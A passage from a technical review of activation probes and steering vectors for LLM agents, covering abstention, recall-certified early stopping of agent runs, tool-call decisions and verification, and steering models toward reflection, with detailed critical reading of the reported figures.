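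On the same questions, semantic entropy beat the probe for two other models, Llama (0.884 to 0.813) and Ministral (0.823 to 0.750), and tied with it for a third, Gemma. Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally helps, and it improves on the entropy measures they tested that need less compute. The benefit over semantic entropy alone is less clear. Averaged over the four models, adding the probe raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.84 on general knowledge, but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.74 on biomedical questions and from 0.70 to 0.69 on medical exam questions. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so differences this small could be noise.

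Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. They also included R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, which are methods for training a model to decide for itself when to abstain. Each of these produces a model with a fixed coverage, so the researchers adjusted the thresholds on the probe and on semantic entropy to match it. They repeated the comparison after training the original models to answer more accurately. The table gives the selective risk, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset:

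| Method setting the coverage | Average coverage | That method's risk | Entropy, original model | Probe, original model | Entropy, after accuracy training | Probe, after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 56% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

The probe was slightly worse than semantic entropy on the original models, but 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points better after accuracy training. The training often made the models' own confidence less informative, especially for Llama, but the researchers could fit new probes to the retrained models' activations.

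TruthRL had a lower risk than either method on the original models, but it was no better at picking out wrong answers. On average, 84.3% of the answers it withheld had been wrong, almost the same as the 84.6% for semantic entropy. TruthRL's risk was lower because it answered more questions correctly. The accuracy-trained models with a probe had a slightly lower average risk than TruthRL, but only because of the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, their average risk was 0.3 points higher.

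A probe's clearest advantage is that it uses much less computation than semantic entropy, which requires generating several extra answers to each question and comparing them. A probe requires labelled answers once, then one small calculation per question. But when Salem and colleagues replaced the model's answer probabilities with a linear probe, the system answered only 5% of questions, compared with 85% using the probabilities. They attribute this to poorly calibrated confidence, but a threshold mostly depends on the order of the scores, so the probe probably ranked the answers badly too.

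For single questions, a probe that detects only difficulty can still be useful, and a probe that does not help correct answers can still help decide when to withhold them, as with the medical questions in *Interpretability without actionability*. Stopping an agent partway through a task is harder because the system checks the same run several times, and any one check can end it.

### Six chances to stop a good run

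Ruan and colleagues call the probe checks in a run's first six rounds "gates". They measure the harm by recall, the share of runs that would have succeeded that pass every gate. A 90% recall target therefore allows the system to stop one in ten runs that would have succeeded.

Each gate has a recall budget, such as 95%, and the system uses the lowest threshold at which a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the survival rate of successful runs is at least that high. Suppose 100 successful calibration runs reach round 1. If a threshold would stop one of them, the 95% lower confidence bound on survival is 95.3%. If it would stop two, the bound is 93.8%. With a budget of 95%, the gate can stop at most one of the 100. When there are too few successful runs to support the budget, the gate stops nothing.

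These guarantees do not carry over to the whole run. Suppose two gates each let through 98% of successful runs. Overall recall is 98% if both gates stop the same successful runs, but 96% if they stop different ones. With six such gates, it could be as low as 88%. Developers cannot calculate overall recall from the six rates alone, because it also depends on how much the groups of stopped runs overlap. They could assume the worst case and set each gate to stop fewer successful runs, so that the combined loss stays acceptable, but the system would then stop very few failing runs.

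Ruan and colleagues instead choose all six budgets together. Each budget can take one of six values from 85% to 100% (100% switches the gate off), giving 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. They replay a separate set of validation runs under every combination and keep the combination that saves the most tokens while meeting the recall target. The search can therefore avoid stopping runs in rounds where the probe is unreliable. For Qwen3-1.7B on the shopping task described below, the probe's AUROC was 0.591 at round 1 and 0.896 at round 3, so stopping runs at round 1 would have ended many good ones.

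Searching so many combinations can turn up one that did well on the validation runs only by chance. The researchers therefore require validation recall to be two percentage points above the target. They tested this margin on one model and environment by repeating the whole procedure with 20 random splits of the data. Recall on new tasks fell short of the target in 6 to 12 of the 20 repeats without the margin, depending on the target, and in 1 to 4 with it. The margin therefore does not guarantee that any particular system will meet the target.

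### What the cascade saved

Ruan and colleagues tested three small models in two simulated environments. In TextCraft, the agent makes an item by following recipes with several steps. In WebShop, it searches an online shop for a product that matches a request. Each of the six combinations had 800 runs, and the researchers set aside 60% of the tasks for the final test. The table shows the share of generated tokens saved, averaged over 20 repeats:

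| Environment | Model | Best single gate, 90% recall | Six gates, 90% recall | Six gates, 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

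Average recall was within 2.4 percentage points of the target for every combination of model, environment and target. The savings varied widely between repeats. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, their standard deviation at 95% recall was 15.8 points, so a single deployment could save far more or far less than the average.

The scores in the table combine activations with a few features of the agent's behaviour, but the latter added nothing. At 95% recall on WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, using activations alone saved 41.6% of tokens, compared with 9.9% for behavioural features alone. These features were simple, such as the number of tokens and error messages so far, so a more sophisticated monitor of behaviour might narrow the gap. Some of the savings may come from recognising hard tasks rather than failing runs, since Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found almost nothing in early activations that distinguished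 successful from failed runs of the same task.

### What it takes to certify a recall target

An operator who needs a formal guarantee must also fix the whole system after choosing the six budgets and test it once on new runs. If the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on recall is above the target, the guarantee holds however many combinations the earlier search tried, provided that future runs resemble the test runs. If the bound is too low, the system does not stop any runs. Ruan and colleagues describe this step as optional, and the savings in the table rely on the two-point margin instead.

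The number of successful runs limits what anyone can certify. If the new sample contains n successful runs and the system stops none of them, the lower bound is the recall ρ for which ρⁿ = 0.05. This gives

highest certifiable recall = 0.05^(1/n)

With 114 successful runs, the highest percentage that can be certified is about 97.4%. Certifying 98% takes 149 successful runs and certifying 99% takes 299, however good the probe is. An agent that succeeds one time in five would need about 1,500 attempts to reach 299 successes.

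These figures assume that the system stops no good runs, but a useful system will stop some. By the same method, a system can stop at most 5 of 114 good runs (4.4%) and still be certified for 90% recall. An operator who wants a certified 90% should therefore expect savings closer to those in the table's 95% column, unless far more labelled runs are available.

### When the savings are worth the lost runs

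Ruan and colleagues also tested the household tasks in ALFWorld, where the probes gave a weaker basis for stopping. Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded in 250 of 477 attempts, so a 90% recall target allows the system to stop about 25 runs that would have succeeded, if it monitors all 250. The system saved 19.7% of tokens at that target, with an average recall of 89.1%, and 10.7% at the 95% target, with a recall of 94.3%. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded only 106 times, too few to support tight thresholds, and the savings fell to between 2% and 4%. Ruan and colleagues consider this failure safe because a system with too little evidence rarely stops a run.

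Whether such savings are worthwhile depends on how many successes the system loses. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give a simple condition. Early stopping lowers the cost per successful run only if

g > m + r

where g is the share of running costs saved, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running costs, and r is the share of good runs stopped. At 90% recall r is 0.10, so a system has to save more than 10% before it gains anything. All six combinations in the table pass this test if monitoring is cheap. For Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, the tokens used per success fall to 0.398/0.90, or 44% of the original amount. For Qwen3-1.7B on ALFWorld, the system set for 90% recall saved 4.3% of tokens and lost 4.0% of successes, so even a small monitoring cost would cancel the gain. Ruan and colleagues counted tokens only, not delays or the cost of extracting activations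 during a live run.

The condition also counts a lost success only as wasted computation. If a good run of the export agent is stopped, there is no backup that night unless somebody restarts it. The saved tokens could be used for new attempts, but Ruan and colleagues did not test whether these would recover the lost successes.

Liang and colleagues' results show that a system can satisfy the condition and still do considerable harm. Their monitor reads an agent's recent text instead of its activations, so it also works with models whose internals are inaccessible. It checks a coding agent at step 5 and every three steps after that. To allow for repeated checks, they took the highest score from each successful calibration run and set a single threshold that would stop at most 5% of those runs.

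On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the monitor stopped 1.0% of the runs that would have succeeded. On a part of SWE-bench Pro, with the same agent and threshold, it stopped 27.8% of such runs (40 of 144), along with 30 of the 69 that would have failed. The cost per solved task still fell by 24.2%, because the stopped runs would have used a lot of computation.

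The monitor's AUC was almost the same on both benchmarks, at 0.622 and 0.614, so the problem was not visible from the AUC. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs were part of the cause. Successful runs had a median of 16 steps on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 13 on SWE-bench Verified, so the monitor had more chances to stop them on Pro. The scores of successful runs may also have shifted. A threshold on a probe's score could fail in the same way. Ruan and colleagues advise refitting the probes and resetting the thresholds on newly labelled runs when conditions change. They have not tested whether a cascade calibrated in one environment works in another.

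## Deciding whether to call a tool or check a proposed call

Stopping a run when the score is high means that a false alarm throws away a good run. A system can also use the score for a smaller decision, such as whether to call a tool or whether to check a call before carrying it out. A mistake then wastes a call or spoils one step, but the run continues.

### Measuring when a model needs a tool

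Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called When2Tool to test how well models decide whether to call a tool. Its 18 environments each have their own tools and type of task. They cover three reasons a model may need a tool: a calculation is too large to do reliably, the model doesn't know a fact, or a procedure has too many steps to follow without a mistake. Fifteen environments contain single tasks, and the other three require a chain of three dependent steps.

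Every environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. Calculations range from 20 + 20 to multiplying numbers in the billions, and factual questions range from naming the capital of France to answering about an invented organisation that appears only in the tool's documents. Without tools, six Qwen3 and Llama models solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones.

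The models behind these averages differed widely. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, solved only 37.0% of the easy tasks, compared with 82.8% for Qwen3-32B. Sun and colleagues therefore labelled the tasks separately for each model. They had each model answer without tools, and labelled a task "tool needed" if the model failed and "tool not needed" if it succeeded.

With tools available and no instruction about when to use them, the models made between 2,118 and 4,377 calls on 2,250 single tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks alone.

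In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models ten attempts at each question without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if any attempt failed. On 4,000 arithmetic problems, the models' decisions disagreed with this label 26.5–54.0% of the time. Qwen3-8B mostly erred by calling a calculator it did not need (38.2% of problems), while Llama-3.2-3B mostly failed to call one it did need (39.0%). A model that was right nine times out of ten still counted as needing the tool, so some of these decisions not to call it were reasonable.

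### From a probe's score to a tool call

Sun and colleagues call their prefill method Probe&Prefill. It makes the decision before the model writes anything:

1. The model processes the prompt, and the system takes the activations at the last input token from every layer and joins them into one long vector.
2. A linear probe, trained on 900 labelled tasks, converts this vector into a probability p that the model needs a tool.
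3. If p is below a threshold τ, the program starts the reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts with "I need to use a tool for this question."
4. The model continues from that sentence, and may still do the opposite.

Raising τ makes the agent skip more calls. For example, a task with p = 0.4 gets the second sentence when τ is 0.3 and the first sentence when τ is 0.5.

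The probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for the six models, and at least 0.81 when the researchers trained it on only 90 tasks. With τ at 0.5, the method had these effects on the single tasks:

| Model | Probe AUROC | Accuracy, default | Accuracy, Probe&Prefill | Calls, default | Calls, Probe&Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 88.2% | 88.3% | 2,709 | 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 89.2% | 88.5% | 2,118 | 1,309 |
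| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 93.7% | 92.4% | 2,211 | 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 94.1% | 90.1% | 2,404 | 1,155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 79.5% | 69.7% | 3,708 | 2,381 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 83.1% | 88.3% | 4,377 | 2,871 |

The 38% reduction in calls and the 1.7-point loss of accuracy are averages. For individual models, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 5.2 points to a loss of 9.8.

Prompting alone did worse than the probe on average. Telling the models to use tools only if necessary cut calls by 4.2%. Telling them that tools are expensive and to use them sparingly saved about as many calls as the probe, but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points overall and by 11.1 points on the hard tasks, where the models needed the tools most.

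Sun and colleagues also told the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. On Qwen3-14B, this gave 92.0% accuracy with 1,589 calls, compared with 94.1% and 1,509 calls for Probe&Prefill at a threshold of 0.3. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% on the smaller Llama model and from 83.1% to 47.9% on the larger one, because the models wrote that they were going to call a tool and then almost never produced a valid call. Since the Llama models failed at formatting the call, these results are little evidence of whether they can recognise that they need a tool.

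The Llama models also only partly followed the prefilled sentence. Raising τ from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced Llama-3.3-70B's calls only from 2,976 to 2,804, so which sentence the model received made little difference. Even at 0.1, however, it made about a third fewer calls than by default. Most of the improvement on this model therefore seems to come from starting the reply with some sentence, and little from the probe's score. A comparison with randomly chosen sentences would test this.

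A stronger version, hard prefill, writes the opening of a tool call or of a final answer, so the model cannot choose between them. Llama-3.3-70B then followed the threshold, but its accuracy fell from 79.0% to 33.9% as τ rose. For Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction to use tools sparingly worked better than either kind of prefill. The instruction gave 81.4% accuracy with 2,868 calls, the ordinary prefill 68.9% with 2,770, and the hard prefill 77.9% with 2,969.

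The researchers then tested the method, using only Qwen3-4B, on six sets of questions from Search-o1, a framework in which the model answers by searching. The largest percentage drop in searches was on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 670 to 297 (56%), and accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%. On HotpotQA, searches fell from 802 to 404 and accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%.

However, a prompt that made tool use mandatory also reduced searches on these two sets, to 312 and 367, with accuracies of 36.0% and 26.0%. The probe's advantage over that prompt is eight questions out of 250 on the first set and seven on the second, which could easily be due to chance. Sun and colleagues also report the best of five thresholds for each set, as measured on the test questions, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would in use.

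### Whether the probe detects need or difficulty

A probe that only recognises difficult tasks is a poor guide to when to interrupt a run, but it could be adequate for deciding whether to call a tool, because the system makes that decision before the attempt begins and tools help most on tasks the model finds hard. The probe would still need to detect difficulty for this particular model, and do so better than simpler signals.

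Sun and colleagues compared the probe on Qwen3-4B with three measures of the model's confidence, using each to choose between the same two sentences. At about 0.76 calls per task, the probe gave 90.4% accuracy. Asking the model whether it could solve the task without tools gave 87.1%, and using the probability that its first token would open a tool call gave 85.6%. The third measure, a confidence rating from 0 to 100, also did worse than the probe at similar numbers of calls. The activations seem to contain useful information that is missing from the model's answers.

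Sun and colleagues also trained a second probe to separate easy tasks from hard ones, regardless of whether the model had solved them. At one threshold it gave 85.5% accuracy with 0.644 calls per task, while the original probe reached 88.5% with 0.582. Labels based on the model's own failures seem to help, but the second probe was trained on 600 tasks instead of 900, none of medium difficulty, which may explain part of the gap. They accept that the original probe could still rely on superficial signs of difficulty.

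The original probe also worked within each level of difficulty, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.91 on medium tasks. But every level mixes 15 environments of varying difficulty, so the probe could learn that a model usually fails at cryptographic hashes and usually gets capital cities right. When the researchers applied probes trained on When2Tool to the Search-o1 questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80, so part of what the probes had learned was specific to the benchmark.

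*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that probes can work even when a request's wording is misleading. The researchers trained probes on four models to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes anything in the world. They then tested the probes on 220 deliberately misleading requests. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests checking a live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. The probes beat the best text-based classifier by about 20 to 24 percentage points.

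The researchers kept only requests that passed checks by another language model, which may have favoured probes on language models. Their labels also describe the request, so they do not show whether a particular model would fail without help.

The list of available tools also affects the activation. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) removed the tool that a request called for and recorded which tool the model named instead. It then tried to predict this replacement from the activation at the last prompt token, taken either before or after the removal. At the last layer, only one of the two activations gave the right answer in 21 cases, and in 18 of those it was the one taken after the removal. A probe trained with one set of tools may therefore give different scores when the set changes, even if the request stays the same.

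Sun and colleagues conclude that models already know when they need tools. Cheng and colleagues' results partly support this. Their probes predicted the need for a tool moderately well on arithmetic but less well on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions designed to catch common misconceptions. In most cases where a model made the wrong decision, the probe had identified the need correctly. But "know" may be too strong, because a probe can extract information that the model never uses.

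They also trained a second probe to predict whether the model would call a tool. In the late layers, at the last input token, the two probes' weights were nearly orthogonal (their dot product was close to zero). If one probe has weights (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), increasing the first number in the activation raises the first probe's score and leaves the second's unchanged. The model's representation of need may therefore have little direct influence on its decision to call.

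### MeCo, an earlier probe-based design

*Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already used a probe to decide when to call a tool. Its method, MeCo, first asks the model whether it needs a tool, and the model replies "Yes" or "No" with a short explanation. A probe then scores the activation at that first word to estimate how sound the model's judgement is. The system compares the score with one threshold for "Yes" and another for "No", and can overrule a weakly supported answer.

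To build the probe, the researchers gave the model pairs of prompts, one calling for good self-assessment and the other not, and subtracted one prompt's activation from the other's. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction in which these differences varied most. Unlike Probe&Prefill, this method does not require running the model on every task to find where it fails.

On Metatool, a benchmark of 1,040 requests, Llama-3-8B with a short prompt correctly decided whether to use a tool 58.3% of the time. Choosing the best threshold on the probability of "Yes" raised this to 62.7%, and MeCo raised it to 74.0%. With a longer prompt that included reasons for using tools and five examples, the three figures were much closer, at 61.9%, 63.5% and 65.0%. Training the model on 4,000 examples of tool decisions helped more than MeCo did. The trained model scored 80.8% with the short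 prompt, and adding MeCo raised its score to 82.3%.

These percentages measure agreement with labels that are the same for every model. They do not measure whether the final answers improved, whereas Sun and colleagues measured both accuracy and the number of calls.

### Detecting errors in a drafted call

A model that has decided to use a tool can still choose the wrong one or pass the wrong arguments. Ordinary software can catch a misspelt parameter or a word where the tool expects a number, but it cannot easily catch a plausible wrong value, such as a real folder that is the wrong destination for the export agent's files.

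Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can detect errors in a model's tool calls in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*. They gave 18 models 750 requests each from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks a model's calls against known correct ones. They trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of each drafted call, using every fifth layer, and left out models that got at least 20% of the calls wrong.

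Probes on most of the remaining models had AUROCs above 0.80 in most layers, with the best results in the middle to late layers. Probes on 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than those on models with around 8 billion. The researchers also tested probes on types of error they hadn't been trained on. For example, they trained probes on wrong values and missing parameters, then tested them on invented tool names. Many AUROCs were still above 0.75, which the researchers interpret as evidence of a general representation of incorrectness.

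But the requests come in different programming languages, and this could explain much of the result. Llama-3.3-70B got 25 of its 600 Python calls wrong, compared with 54 of its 150 Java and JavaScript calls. Suppose a predictor gives every Java and JavaScript call a high score and every Python call a low one, without examining the call itself. With 79 wrong calls and 671 correct ones, there are 53,009 pairs:

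- In 54 × 575 = 31,050 pairs, the wrong call is in Java or JavaScript and the correct one is in Python, so the order is right.
- In 54 × 96 + 25 × 575 = 19,559 pairs, both calls have the same score, and each pair counts as half.

The AUROC is (31,050 + 9,779.5) / 53,009, or about 0.77. Pooling across languages creates the same problem as pooling across tasks. Testing on new types of error does not rule this out, because those errors could also be more common in Java and JavaScript. The probes may well detect more than the language, but establishing how much would require calculating AUROC within each language.

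The false alarm rate is also high. To catch 90% of the wrong calls, probes on the 70-billion-parameter models had to flag about 34% of the correct ones, and probes on the smaller models flagged 50–60%. If a large model makes 1,000 calls and 100 are wrong, the probe would flag 90 wrong calls and about 306 correct ones, so fewer than one in four flagged calls would be wrong. The system could check the flagged calls, but blocking them all would stop too many correct ones.

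A probe on the drafted call also has a more basic limit, because activations can't contain information that the model has never received. When the export agent first calls export_files, nothing in its context suggests that the command has been renamed, so the system has to get the new name from the environment.

### What a check can consist of

A wrong call can pass the most obvious check, which is whether the conditions for the call hold. In an example from *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. It confirms the amount and the guest list but misses a message in which one guest cancelled.

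Their method, BlackSwan, has the agent look for evidence that its proposed call is wrong:

1. **Expect.** The model predicts what the call will achieve. The export agent might predict that export_files will copy tonight's files to the backup folder.
2. **Suspect.** The model lists specific ways in which the call could fail, each tied to a part of its code. The command might be out of date, or the folder path might be wrong.
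3. **Test.** The agent looks for evidence on each suspicion, using earlier observations or new actions that change nothing, such as listing the available commands. It then marks each suspicion as true, false or impossible to settle before the call.

If any suspicion turns out to be true, the system withholds the call and the agent drafts another using what it has found. For example, the export agent might replace export_files with export_archive. If no suspicion turns out to be true, the call goes ahead.

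Oh and colleagues tested BlackSwan on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and payments. On its 417 hardest tasks, Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4% without verification and 84.7% with BlackSwan. The best result for ACCORD, an earlier method that looks for evidence in favour of a call, was 69.8%. On WebShop, the success rate rose from 38.1% to 50.8% with BlackSwan.

The agent does better when it writes down its doubts before testing them. With the model's extended reasoning turned off, the agent completed 81.6% of the hardest AppWorld tasks using the full method. This fell to 72.7% when it came up with its doubts during testing, almost the same as the 72.6% it reached when it looked for supporting evidence in that way. Oh and colleagues think an agent that raises and tests doubts together tends to raise only those it expects to resolve easily.

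BlackSwan chooses which calls to check by their type rather than with an activation probe. It checks every call that could change something and lets read-only calls through. This is safe but expensive. On three of the four models, BlackSwan completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as the unchecked agent, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. It also rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, and the agent had to draft a replacement for each.

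A probe could reduce the number of checks by choosing which calls to check. At the error and false-alarm rates in the 1,000-call example, the system would check 396 calls instead of 1,000 and miss 10 of the 100 wrong ones. Nobody has shown that those rates would hold in AppWorld, where many mistakes depend on facts the agent has not yet looked up. It may still be better to check every call that could delete records or move money.

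### Changing the decision inside the model

Probe&Prefill influences the decision through a sentence, which some models ignore. Another option is to change the activations that control the decision. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for these activations in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, using pairs of coding requests that differ in one verb. Qwen3-8B starts a tool call when asked to "write" a function, but replies in ordinary text when asked to "discuss" the same function.

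They first located the decision with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. Copying the layer 24 activation at the last prompt token from a "write" run into the matching "discuss" run made the model start a tool call every time. They then subtracted the "discuss" activation from the "write" activation in each of 300 pairs and averaged the differences to get a steering vector for tool calls. On 200 new pairs, adding the vector made the model start a call on every "discuss" request, and subtracting it prevented a call on every "write" request.

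The same vector worked less reliably in long customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, with 16 to 43 tools available. Subtracting it prevented 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it produced calls in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. Random vectors of the same length changed 1.5% and 0.0% of these decisions, respectively. Vectors built the same way also worked on six other models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, though the Granite model's vector had less effect in new kinds of task.

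In these experiments, the researchers changed one activation and the decision changed with it, which is causal evidence, whereas a probe's accuracy shows only a correlation. The results also suggest why models call tools too often. With a neutral request, Qwen3-8B started a tool call with a probability of 0.85. Without the prompt's instructions for formatting a call, the probability was almost zero, and with only those instructions it was 1.00. Requests to discuss or analyse seem to suppress this tendency to call tools. When the researchers switched off five internal features that contributed to the suppression, the model started calls on 25.5% of such requests.

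However, Gong and colleagues did not test whether the calls were necessary, used the right tool or had the right arguments. Adding the vector makes a call more likely whether or not the model needs one. A system could use a need probe to decide when to add or subtract the vector, instead of prefilling a sentence, but neither they nor Sun and colleagues tried this. Cheng and colleagues' nearly orthogonal probes suggest that such a system would need one direction to detect the need for a tool and another to make the model call one.

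## Steering a model toward checking and correcting itself

Gong and colleagues' vector makes a model more likely to call a tool. Researchers have built similar vectors that make a model recheck its work, or drop one approach and try another. An operator could use such a vector to push the export agent to look again at the empty list without adding a sentence to its context. But the agent would not learn from the vector that the command has a new name, and extra checking helps only if it fixes more mistakes than it causes.

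### Building a vector for backtracking

Venhoff and colleagues' backtracking vector is the average activation in backtracking passages minus the overall average. To find the passages, they ran reasoning models on 500 tasks and used GPT-4o to label where a model backtracked or expressed uncertainty. In the backtracking average, they included the token just before each passage, where the model may be deciding what to do next, and up to ten tokens of the passage itself. They then scaled the vector to match the length of the average activation.

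Suppose an activation has only three numbers, and the average activation is (2, 1, 2) overall and (2.6, 1, 1.2) in backtracking passages. The difference is (0.6, 0, −0.8), which has length 1. The overall average has length 3, so multiplying the difference by 3 gives the steering vector, (1.8, 0, −2.4).

To choose a layer, Venhoff and colleagues estimated how much adding each layer's vector would change the model's next-token predictions. They did this by multiplying the vector by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the activation. They picked the layer with the largest estimated effect, excluding early layers, whose vectors mostly captured particular words. For backtracking, they chose layer 12 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and layers 17 and 29 in two Qwen models.

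Venhoff and colleagues found that, on 50 new tasks, adding the vector for uncertainty made the models express more doubt and subtracting it made them express less. They measured only how much of the text showed each behaviour, so it is unclear whether the answers improved.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, investigated where the backtracking vector comes from. They ran the same reasoning texts through a reasoning model and Llama-3.1-8B, the base model it was trained from, and built a vector from each model's activations at layer 10. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, by about as much as adding its own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack, which suggests that the later training taught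 the model to use a representation it already had.

The best vectors came from tokens 8 to 13 places before the backtracking began. They did not directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", so they seem to capture something that leads to backtracking rather than the words that signal it. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, but the vector had a much larger effect.

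The same direction was a poor probe for backtracking. Activations often pointed along it when no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked when they did not. Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction is one of several signals behind the behaviour. As with tool calls, detecting a problem and changing the model's response may therefore require different directions. Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model and, like Venhoff and colleagues, did not measure accuracy.

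### How reflection affects accuracy and length

In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy as well as behaviour. They split a model's reasoning into steps at blank lines and counted a step as reflection if it contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". They then averaged the first-token activations across the reflection steps and subtracted the same average for the other steps.

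During generation, they added the vector only at the first token of each new step, where the model either moves on or looks back. Adding it at every token lets small disturbances build up, because each altered token affects the ones after it. On the 8-billion-parameter model, steering at every token greatly reduced accuracy at strengths below −0.2 or above +0.3, while steering only at the start of each step kept accuracy close to normal well beyond that range.

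The table shows results for two sets of maths problems, averaged over ten runs. "Less reflection" means a strength of −0.96, which subtracts almost all of the average difference between the two kinds of step, and "more reflection" means +0.48.

| Problems | Model | Accuracy, unsteered | Less reflection: accuracy | Less reflection: tokens | More reflection: accuracy | More reflection: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
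| GSM8K | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.1% | −1.8 points | −49% | +0.2 points | +124% |
| GSM8K | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 95.2% | −0.1 points | −43% | −0.3 points | +185% |
| GSM8K | QwQ-32B | 96.5% | −0.1 points | −32% | −0.1 points | +52% |
| MATH-500 | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 86.0% | −3.8 points | −32% | +0.9 points | +50% |
| MATH-500 | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 91.4% | −2.2 points | −32% | +0.4 points | +75% |
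| MATH-500 | QwQ-32B | 93.1% | −0.3 points | −21% | +0.0 points | +33% |

Extra reflection used many more tokens and never raised accuracy by a full point. Yan and colleagues conclude that much reflection is redundant, especially in stronger models. But the smallest model lost accuracy when it reflected less, including 7.7 points on high-school computer science questions.

Those losses depended on how often the model could solve a problem. On MATH-500 questions it normally solved 50–80% of the time, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.2%. On questions it solved less than half the time, accuracy barely changed, from 12.5% to 12.3%. Reflection seems to help most with problems within the model's reach, which resemble the near misses that Subhnil and colleagues described, but the 50–80% group had only 41 questions.

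Yan and colleagues also found that activations along the reflection direction predicted whether GSM8K answers were correct, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.85. They interpret this as a sign that uncertainty triggers reflection. But the AUROCs are calculated across different questions, so the direction may partly track question difficulty.

### Checking again without becoming less confident

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested how closely a model's rechecking of an answer is related to its uncertainty about that answer in three models with 32 billion parameters. Most of the rechecking did not change the answer. In 84–89% of runs, depending on the model, the model proposed only one distinct answer but proposed it between five and nine times on average.

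Researchers built a confidence vector and a commitment vector from a model's activations. For the confidence vector, they interrupted the model after it proposed an answer, had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ones. For the commitment vector, they subtracted the average activation at earlier proposed answers from the average at the final one, after which the model stops reasoning. The two vectors were nearly orthogonal around the layers that mattered most for backtracking, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028.

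Subtracting the confidence vector lowered the models' stated confidence by 3.3 to 5.2 points and made a backtracking word such as "Wait" 36 to 42 percentage points more likely to come next. Subtracting the commitment vector made such a word 26 to 43 percentage points more likely. It lowered stated confidence by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, even though the researchers chose the version of the vector that shifted confidence most. Lower confidence led to more rechecking, but rechecking could also increase with almost no loss of confidence. If the export agent responded this way, it could examine the empty list again and report, just as confidently, that the export was complete.

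Models also sometimes stop when they are not confident, saying they have spent long enough on the problem. Neither vector indicates whether the answer is right.

When Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues raised the model's confidence continuously after a mid-run proposal, the remaining reasoning became about 1,300 tokens shorter. Lowering confidence made it about 2,500 tokens longer and added 4.75 proposals on average. Accuracy hardly changed, but they had chosen steering strengths that kept it roughly constant.

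The timing of the steering also mattered. Slightly increasing confidence from the first token shortened responses by 8–20% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. Waiting until the model had written 5,000 tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy but about halved the reduction in length. The researchers suggest that early steering makes models overconfident at steps where backtracking would have helped.

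### Recovering from inserted mistakes

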